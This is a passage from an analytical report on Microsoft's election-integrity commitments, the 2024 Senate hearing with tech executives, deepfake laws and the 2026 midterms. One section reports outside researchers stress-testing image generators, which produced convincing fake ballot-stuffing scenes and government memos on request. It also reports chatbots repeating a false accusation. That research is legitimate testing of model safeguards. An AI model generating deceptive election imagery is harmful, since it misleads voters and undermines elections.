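| Develop provenance and detection technology | Content Credentials, detection models | Met |
| Assess models for election risk | Nothing specific | Not met |
| Seek to detect deceptive content | LinkedIn labels, candidates' reporting page | Met |
| Seek to address what is found | Possible lawsuits and data sharing | Met |
| Share methods across the industry | C2PA, Truepic, TrueMedia | Met |
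| Be open with the public | Measures taken, but no removal figures | Partly met |
| Engage civil society and experts | TrueMedia, grants to non-profits | Met |
| Support public awareness | Training, campaigns, an online quiz | Met |

This is one of the better records among the signatories, but "met" means only that a company described enough specific actions. The researchers accepted the companies' claims without checking them. They had little alternative, because the accord provided for no independent audit and set no agreed measures of progress. Because the ratings relied on the companies' own reports, model assessment was rated "not met" when Microsoft reported nothing on it, though the company may have done some work.

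Keeping the best rating also hides when Microsoft earned it. Its final scores are the same as those for its reply to Warner, written months before the American election, because neither later report improved any of them. The scores therefore mostly reflect what Microsoft said it was doing in the first half of 2024. LinkedIn, which signed separately, was rated as meeting only two commitments, at least partly because Microsoft answered for its subsidiary and the researchers counted only passages that named LinkedIn.

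Smith rightly discussed account security in a separate part of his statement. AccountGuard was available in 35 countries and covered the personal accounts of election workers and their immediate families, which was useful when Iranian hackers were breaking into personal email. Microsoft also planned a situation room for the election. The accord's signatories had called investment in cybersecurity essential, but none of their eight commitments required it. AccountGuard also cannot make up for a missing assessment of image generators.

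### By the 2026 midterms

The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024, so Microsoft could drop any of them afterwards without violating the accord. It is unclear whether the company kept its Content Integrity tools going. An undated Microsoft web page offers them to campaigns and newsrooms, but its mention of "a year where billions of people will vote" suggests that the text dates from 2024. Masterson reported that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, had used the tools, becoming the first chief election official to use Content Credentials for messages to voters.

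Microsoft renewed its public campaign but changed its focus. In 2024, "Check. Recheck. Vote." had warned mainly about deepfakes. Microsoft (2026) announced in September that the campaign would now teach people to check answers from AI chatbots and AI-generated search summaries by opening the cited sources, comparing them with others and relying on official information about voting. The change made sense because voters were increasingly asking AI about elections, and it meant that Microsoft was now warning voters about a kind of product it sells.

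Warner was still pressing the industry in March, when he sent a new letter to technology companies (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). In October, Democrats warned of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).

Tests that autumn gave them grounds for concern. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 151,872 answers that seven AI services, including Copilot, gave to common voter questions about 63 contested races. The services gave inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates, and their answers differed significantly between English and Spanish. Accuracy also varied substantially among the services, so the overall result does not show how accurate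 Copilot was.

Image tools did worse when Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular ones between February and August 2026. Every one produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing a drop box with postal ballots or a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes, even those they had made themselves. They still failed after a California law began requiring companies to attach provenance data and offer free detection tools.

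In October the researchers repeated the test on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, apparently OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Ahmed's main examples come from other companies' tools, so they are better evidence about the industry than about Microsoft. But they show that the accord's second commitment was practical, because a small team outside the companies could assess the models and publish what it found.

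The most direct test of Microsoft came from Russia. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika and elsewhere linked the video to Storm-1516, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). The group had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

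Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did Google's Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and used to direct ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, blames what researchers call a data void. When a claim is new, reliable outlets may not have covered it yet, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mainly the pages that promote it. Storm-1516 makes this worse by regularly surrounding its videos with supporting websites, though Brandt thinks the group may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. Microsoft had acknowledged the general risk in September, saying that election information "changes quickly and can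 be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context".

It is unclear how many voters saw Copilot's answer, and NewsGuard's test does not show how long the error lasted. GZERO Media reported that news outlets projected Talarico's victory on 3 November.

The accord would not have covered Copilot's mistake even in 2024, because the chatbot answered in text. Microsoft's new advice to voters might have helped more. The pages that Google's search summary cited for the accusation did not mention it, so anyone who opened them would have had good reason to doubt the summary.

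## The senators' questions and Smith's requests to Congress

Warner had been in Munich when the companies launched the accord. Seven months later he told them he was still wondering "where is the beef?" He said some of the 27 signatories had ignored his letters about it.

### Had the companies kept their promises?

Warner's main exhibit, slides of the spoofed Fox News and Washington Post pages, had little to do with the accord. The pages carried real journalists' bylines and realistic advertisements and had appeared on Facebook and X. Clegg answered that Meta had just banned Rossiya Segodnya, which he said had "spawned a lot of this activity". This was a weak answer because the FBI had traced the pages to other Russian companies, which a ban on state broadcasters would not cover.

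Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether each company removed such pages once it knew of them. Smith said yes, and argued that this was not a political decision because the pages were counterfeits that used another company's trademark to deceive people. Rubio had just made much the same argument, which is useful because a company can remove a fake Washington Post page without deciding whether the article on it is true. Removal is slow, though, if the company waits for the trademark's owner to complain, as Walker suggested Google did. When Heinrich asked why removal took so long, Smith said that AI was speeding up detection, but he gave no removal times.

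Walker and Warner also disagreed over advertising. Walker recalled that Google's review of the 2016 election had found less than $4,000 of Russian spending. Warner replied that, as recently as January, the Treasury had said Google and Meta were still letting Russian influence actors, including some under sanctions, use their advertising tools.

He then asked the companies how many Americans had seen the fake pages and how many advertisements had got through, and wanted preliminary figures by the middle of the following week. He also asked all three for their "surge capacity" in the 48 hours after the polls closed. Smith had partly answered this in his written statement, where he promised a situation room in contact with those of other companies, and Microsoft's highest level of technical support during election week, but the statement included no staffing figures. The Record concluded that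 the three companies "had few answers".

Fred Humphries, Microsoft's vice president for US government affairs, later answered the committee's written questions. According to the contents page of the Senate Intelligence Committee's printed record, his replies run from page 71 to page 84, but the web edition leaves them out, along with Google's and Meta's. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft ever gave the committee a surge plan. (The letter that Microsoft sent Warner earlier in 2024 is a separate document about the accord.)

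### Speech and the word "foreign"

Rubio did not object to removing fake newspapers. He contrasted this with a harder case, in which an American sincerely argues that the United States should stay out of the war in Ukraine, and Russian bots spread the argument because Vladimir Putin agrees with it. A company can delete the bots, but the American may now look like a Russian asset.

Rubio's example of the damage was the New York Post's 2020 story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of Joe Biden. Twitter locked the newspaper's account, and Facebook showed the story to fewer people for several days to give fact-checkers time to examine it, which they never did. Rubio said the companies had acted because of a letter in which 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story looked like Russian disinformation. But both companies acted on 14 October, the day the story appeared,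 and the letter came out on 19 October. His underlying worry still holds, because the companies had restricted a real story on a mistaken suspicion.

King thought they should draw the line at the word "foreign". He did not want companies or the government to be "the arbiters of truth", and Smith agreed that they should start with that word. But King's line doesn't settle Rubio's case, where the opinion is American and only the amplification is foreign.

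Clegg gave a better answer, saying that Meta looked mainly for networks of fake accounts, whatever they posted, so it could remove the Russian accounts amplifying the American's post and leave the post itself up. This method would not catch an operation like Tenet Media, which used Russian money to pay real commentators. It also suits social networks better than Google. Walker told Ossoff that Google had less information about users' behaviour than a social network and had to consider the content too, which increases the risk of suppressing genuine opinions.

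King also suggested education. Estonian politicians had told him that their voters shrugged off propaganda with "Oh, hell, it is just the Russians again". When King asked whether this was a reasonable approach, Smith said "Absolutely". In support, Walker cited independent research that found YouTube's short videos about manipulative techniques made people more resistant to false news, sometimes for months. Smith praised the project but could cite only the reach of Microsoft's own advertisements, not their effect.

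### Cotton's ducks and geese

Cotton thought the subject was overblown. He said the committee's report had found that Twitter users produced more election content in about three hours in 2016 than all the Russian agents combined. He was far less worried about "memes and YouTube videos" than that a foreign state might steal a campaign's plans, delete voter registration files or cut off a city's electricity on election day. He also considered them less serious than what American companies had done to the Hunter Biden laptop story.

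He then asked Smith about AI-made pictures of Trump rescuing ducks and geese. Smith replied that his greatest worries about the election did "not involve ducks or geese".

Smith conceded very little here, because nobody mistakes such a picture for a photograph and he had not listed anything like it among the foreign operations. Cotton's three-hour comparison is also weaker than it sounds, since it counts only what people posted, not how many read it or whom the Russians were targeting. Even a few posts can be dangerous if they bring angry people to the same street. Warner recalled that in 2016 Russian operatives had tried to set a pro-Muslim group and a Texas separatist group against each other, and said that only law enforcement had prevented Americans from getting hurt.

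Even so, Cotton's ranking was sensible and fit Smith's evidence, which was strongest on hacking. But Cotton offered no evidence that suppressing the laptop story influenced more voters than foreign propaganda did.

### Labels and the late fake

Collins wanted a remedy that would not require anyone to judge whether a post was true. She asked why a post from Russia could not be marked with an "R", so that readers would know it was not from "Joe, down the street". Smith called this "a really interesting idea" but suggested instead helping Americans attach credentials to their own material and protecting those credentials against removal.

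Collins's idea depends on finding a post's origin, which is difficult. King noted that a Russian operative might work through a server in Georgia, and Senator James Lankford said that nobody can tell where a post began after people have shared it fifty times. X tried something similar in November 2025, when it began displaying the country where an account is based. Anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network, so such a label will mostly expose careless operators.

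Ossoff asked about a convincing fake recording of a candidate that appears just before an election, when the rival campaign has no interest in admitting that it is fake. Smith had called this situation the most dangerous. He wanted "an extraordinarily high level of confidence approaching certainty" before companies acted. He thought AI tools and the judgement of many human viewers could identify a great deal, and that the most important step might then be to alert the public.

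Ossoff then asked what the companies would do if they could show that the recording was fake but not that a foreign state was behind it. Clegg said Meta would label it and could also show it to fewer people. Smith agreed that notifying the public and labelling were "the essence" of the response. Walker added that Google would tell the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which exchanged information with companies about such operations.

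None of the three said they would leave the recording alone because it might be American. So in the hardest case, the companies asked only whether the recording was fake and did not rely on King's distinction.

Smith's standard of near-certainty is reasonable for deleting political speech but seems too strict for labeling it, and he did not distinguish the two. A company that waits two days to be sure may label a recording after the vote. It would make more sense to warn people early that a recording is in doubt and require near-certainty only for removal.

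### "We need laws"

Senator Michael Bennet said the companies planned to spend $170 billion on AI over 18 months, and asked how much they were investing to protect elections. Clegg said Meta had spent about $5 billion on safety and security in the past year, a figure that covers far more than elections. Smith gave no figure. He called the technology industry "the engine of growth" and accepted that it had a high responsibility to protect elections, then changed the subject to Congress, saying "We need laws." He said the country had debated privacy endlessly but had "a shortage of decision making".

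At the end of the hearing, Warner agreed that Congress's record on social media and AI was "virtually zero", with the possible exception of TikTok, but he also blamed the companies. Their chief executives had all raised their hands when Senator Chuck Schumer asked who wanted regulation, but Warner said that "everybody is for it in theory until you see words on the page."

In his written statement, Smith endorsed one bill by name. For his other two requests, he described only what a law should achieve.

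Smith asked for a **deepfake fraud statute**, a separate law that prosecutors, including state attorneys general, could use against AI-generated fraud and scams. He did not define the offence or explain which frauds existing law fails to cover. The request has more to do with voice-cloning scams than with elections, and American prosecutors can seldom arrest Russian operatives in any case. The law would also place responsibility on people who misuse AI tools, which suits Microsoft because it sells such tools.

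Smith asked Congress to require companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic content with "state-of-the-art provenance tooling". He also supported section 511 of that year's intelligence bill, which aimed to protect these marks from tampering. Microsoft already attached Content Credentials to its images, so a mandate would have cost it less than competitors that did not already label theirs. A Russian group running its own copy of a freely available model could ignore the rule.

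Two Democrats, Klobuchar and Chris Coons, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Collins, sponsored the **Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act**. As Smith described it, the bill would ban the use of AI to make materially deceptive content that falsely depicts federal candidates in political advertisements. It has exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms, and would give candidates a way to seek redress. The bill would not have covered the staged hit-and-run video or the spoofed newspapers, because neither depended on AI. It might not have covered even the fake Harris rally video if a court decided that an ordinary post on X was not an advertisement.

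None of the three appears to have become federal law by December 2026. The sponsors of the election bill reintroduced it in March 2025. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed that May, made it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent, but does not deal with fraud or elections. California adopted a provenance rule, and the European Union's transparency obligations for AI-generated content took effect in August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*.

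The White House preferred voluntary promises. Mills reports that six AI developers signed a commitment there on 30 September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding" but no federal agency can enforce. Rijo (2026) describes in *Democrats win Congress* how Republicans in Congress hoped to override state AI laws until the midterms upset their plans. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are tracking the inquiries that lawmakers have promised, with elections as one category. Starting an investigation is much easier than passing a law, especially while Trump can veto legislation.

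### State laws in court

There was no federal law on election deepfakes, but Warner told the hearing that Alabama, Texas, Michigan, Florida and California had already passed significant rules, and he wished Congress would borrow from them. Smith recommended that states ban "materially deceptive" AI advertisements or require disclosure, with exceptions to protect free speech.

Senator Tom Cotton saw laws against election deepfakes as censorship. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed three such bills the day before, and Cotton asked whether the tech companies would now have people arrested for goose memes. This was an exaggeration, since the main California law relied on civil lawsuits. But he also raised a serious question when he asked who was "going to draw that line" between harmless and dangerous fakes.

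Christopher Kohls, who had parodied Harris's campaign advertising with an AI copy of her voice, took that question to court. A federal judge blocked most of the main California law in October 2024, two weeks after the hearing, and struck it down in August 2025. A second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, was struck down mainly because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Mills reports that by September 2026 federal courts had also struck down laws in Montana and Hawaii on free-speech grounds, while more than 30 inconsistent state schemes remained.

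The constitutional objection is that the government generally may not ban political speech just because it is false. A state must show that narrower measures would not work, and opponents can usually name several, including rebuttal by the candidate, fact-checking and existing defamation law. Satire makes such bans harder to defend. California allowed labelled parody, but Kohls complained that the required label would have filled his screen.

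Supporters of these laws can answer that a cloned voice is different from a false opinion, because voters know to be sceptical of what one politician says about another but have little reason to doubt what they hear a candidate say. Rebuttal may come too late, and a defamation case can outlast the term of office. This argument seems right for a realistic forgery released just before the vote. A law confined to such forgeries would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge, but it would miss most of what Smith described to the senators. The exceptions in the federal bill he endorsed, and its limit to advertisements, likewise help it in court but reduce its value against foreign influence operations.

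### Warner's letters of 2026

In 2026, Warner again asked companies for voluntary commitments. His 16 March letter to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that voluntary efforts were "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but that together with state laws they were among the only meaningful protections available (Warner, 2026). MeriTalk lists 17 recipients, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Warner acknowledged that manipulated media had largely failed to affect the 2024 elections, but argued that AI had improved enormously since.

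The letter asked companies that make AI models or editing software for six things. They should:

- attach credentials and visible watermarks to what their products make;
- require the same of other companies that build on their tools;
- share detection methods with platforms and news organisations;
- set up rapid help for journalists and civil society groups checking suspicious media;
- let victims of impersonation report it;
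- look for impersonation campaigns themselves and warn the victims.

Microsoft had not answered the second request in 2024. Warner had ten more requests for social media platforms, including one for a public database of manipulated election content. He was now asking about "generative and manipulated media", a broader category than the accord's definition. It would include a deceptively edited real video, but still not a scene staged by actors.

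In August, 18 lawmakers, including Representative Kevin Mullin, complained to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta had weakened its election safeguards, according to Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). The fact-checking that Clegg had defended to Rubio had already ended in the United States. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would drop the programme there, and did so that April.

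By October the tone was harsher. Warner told Virginia reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 companies about their promise to remove or clearly label AI election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*. This was probably the same letter in which senior Democrats accused the industry of "backsliding". According to DiMolfetta, they wanted stronger safeguards against deceptive AI content, false voting information and foreign influence campaigns.

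Microsoft does not appear to have published a reply to either letter. The voter campaign it announced in September was public education, whereas Warner's requests mostly concerned its products. Other companies did step up their work near the vote. On 3 November, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) described leading AI developers reviving a method that social media companies had used in earlier elections. This was some response to the pressure, but war rooms opened around election day cannot replace the measures Warner had requested in March.

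### The loss of federal partners

Smith and Walker both assumed that the government would be available to work with them, but the relationship was already fragile. ArcaMax reported at the time of the hearing that the Biden administration and the largest companies had stopped discussing online election threats for part of the previous year while they waited for a court ruling. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and by September Walker was describing regular work with the FBI's task force.

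Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded that task force in February 2025, less than five months after Walker had named it as the place to report a last-minute deepfake. In August, the new Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced she would wind down ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center. The administration argued that such units were redundant or had helped officials suppress Americans' speech, an argument close to Rubio's complaint at the hearing. In a letter published by Senator Alex Padilla, Senate Democrats objected that agencies had "shuttered offices" tracking foreign influence and cut election security staff and money at the FBI and CISA.

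Congress was also receiving less information. In September 2025 Warner and Padilla asked Gabbard whether she had ordered the agencies to stop reporting on foreign election threats, according to Defense One's *Senators call for election-security briefing from intel chief* (2025). Two ODNI officials finally briefed some Senate staff on 8 May 2026. The FBI and CISA had still not given the briefings senators requested, according to a June letter released by Senator Mark Warner (2026). In September Democrats warned the Department of Homeland Security that "time is running out" to help state and local officials, according to McLaughlin's (2026) *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*.

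These cuts affect companies, which can seldom obtain evidence like the planning documents behind the spoofed newspapers. With fewer federal investigators gathering such evidence, companies must rely more on timing and resemblance to attribute an operation, and that kind of evidence is the most likely to lead to another mistake like the one over the laptop.

A government can also misuse attribution. Before the 2026 midterms, the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees prepared in case Trump blamed foreign interference for results he disliked, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). They wanted senior intelligence officials to be reachable immediately if he did.
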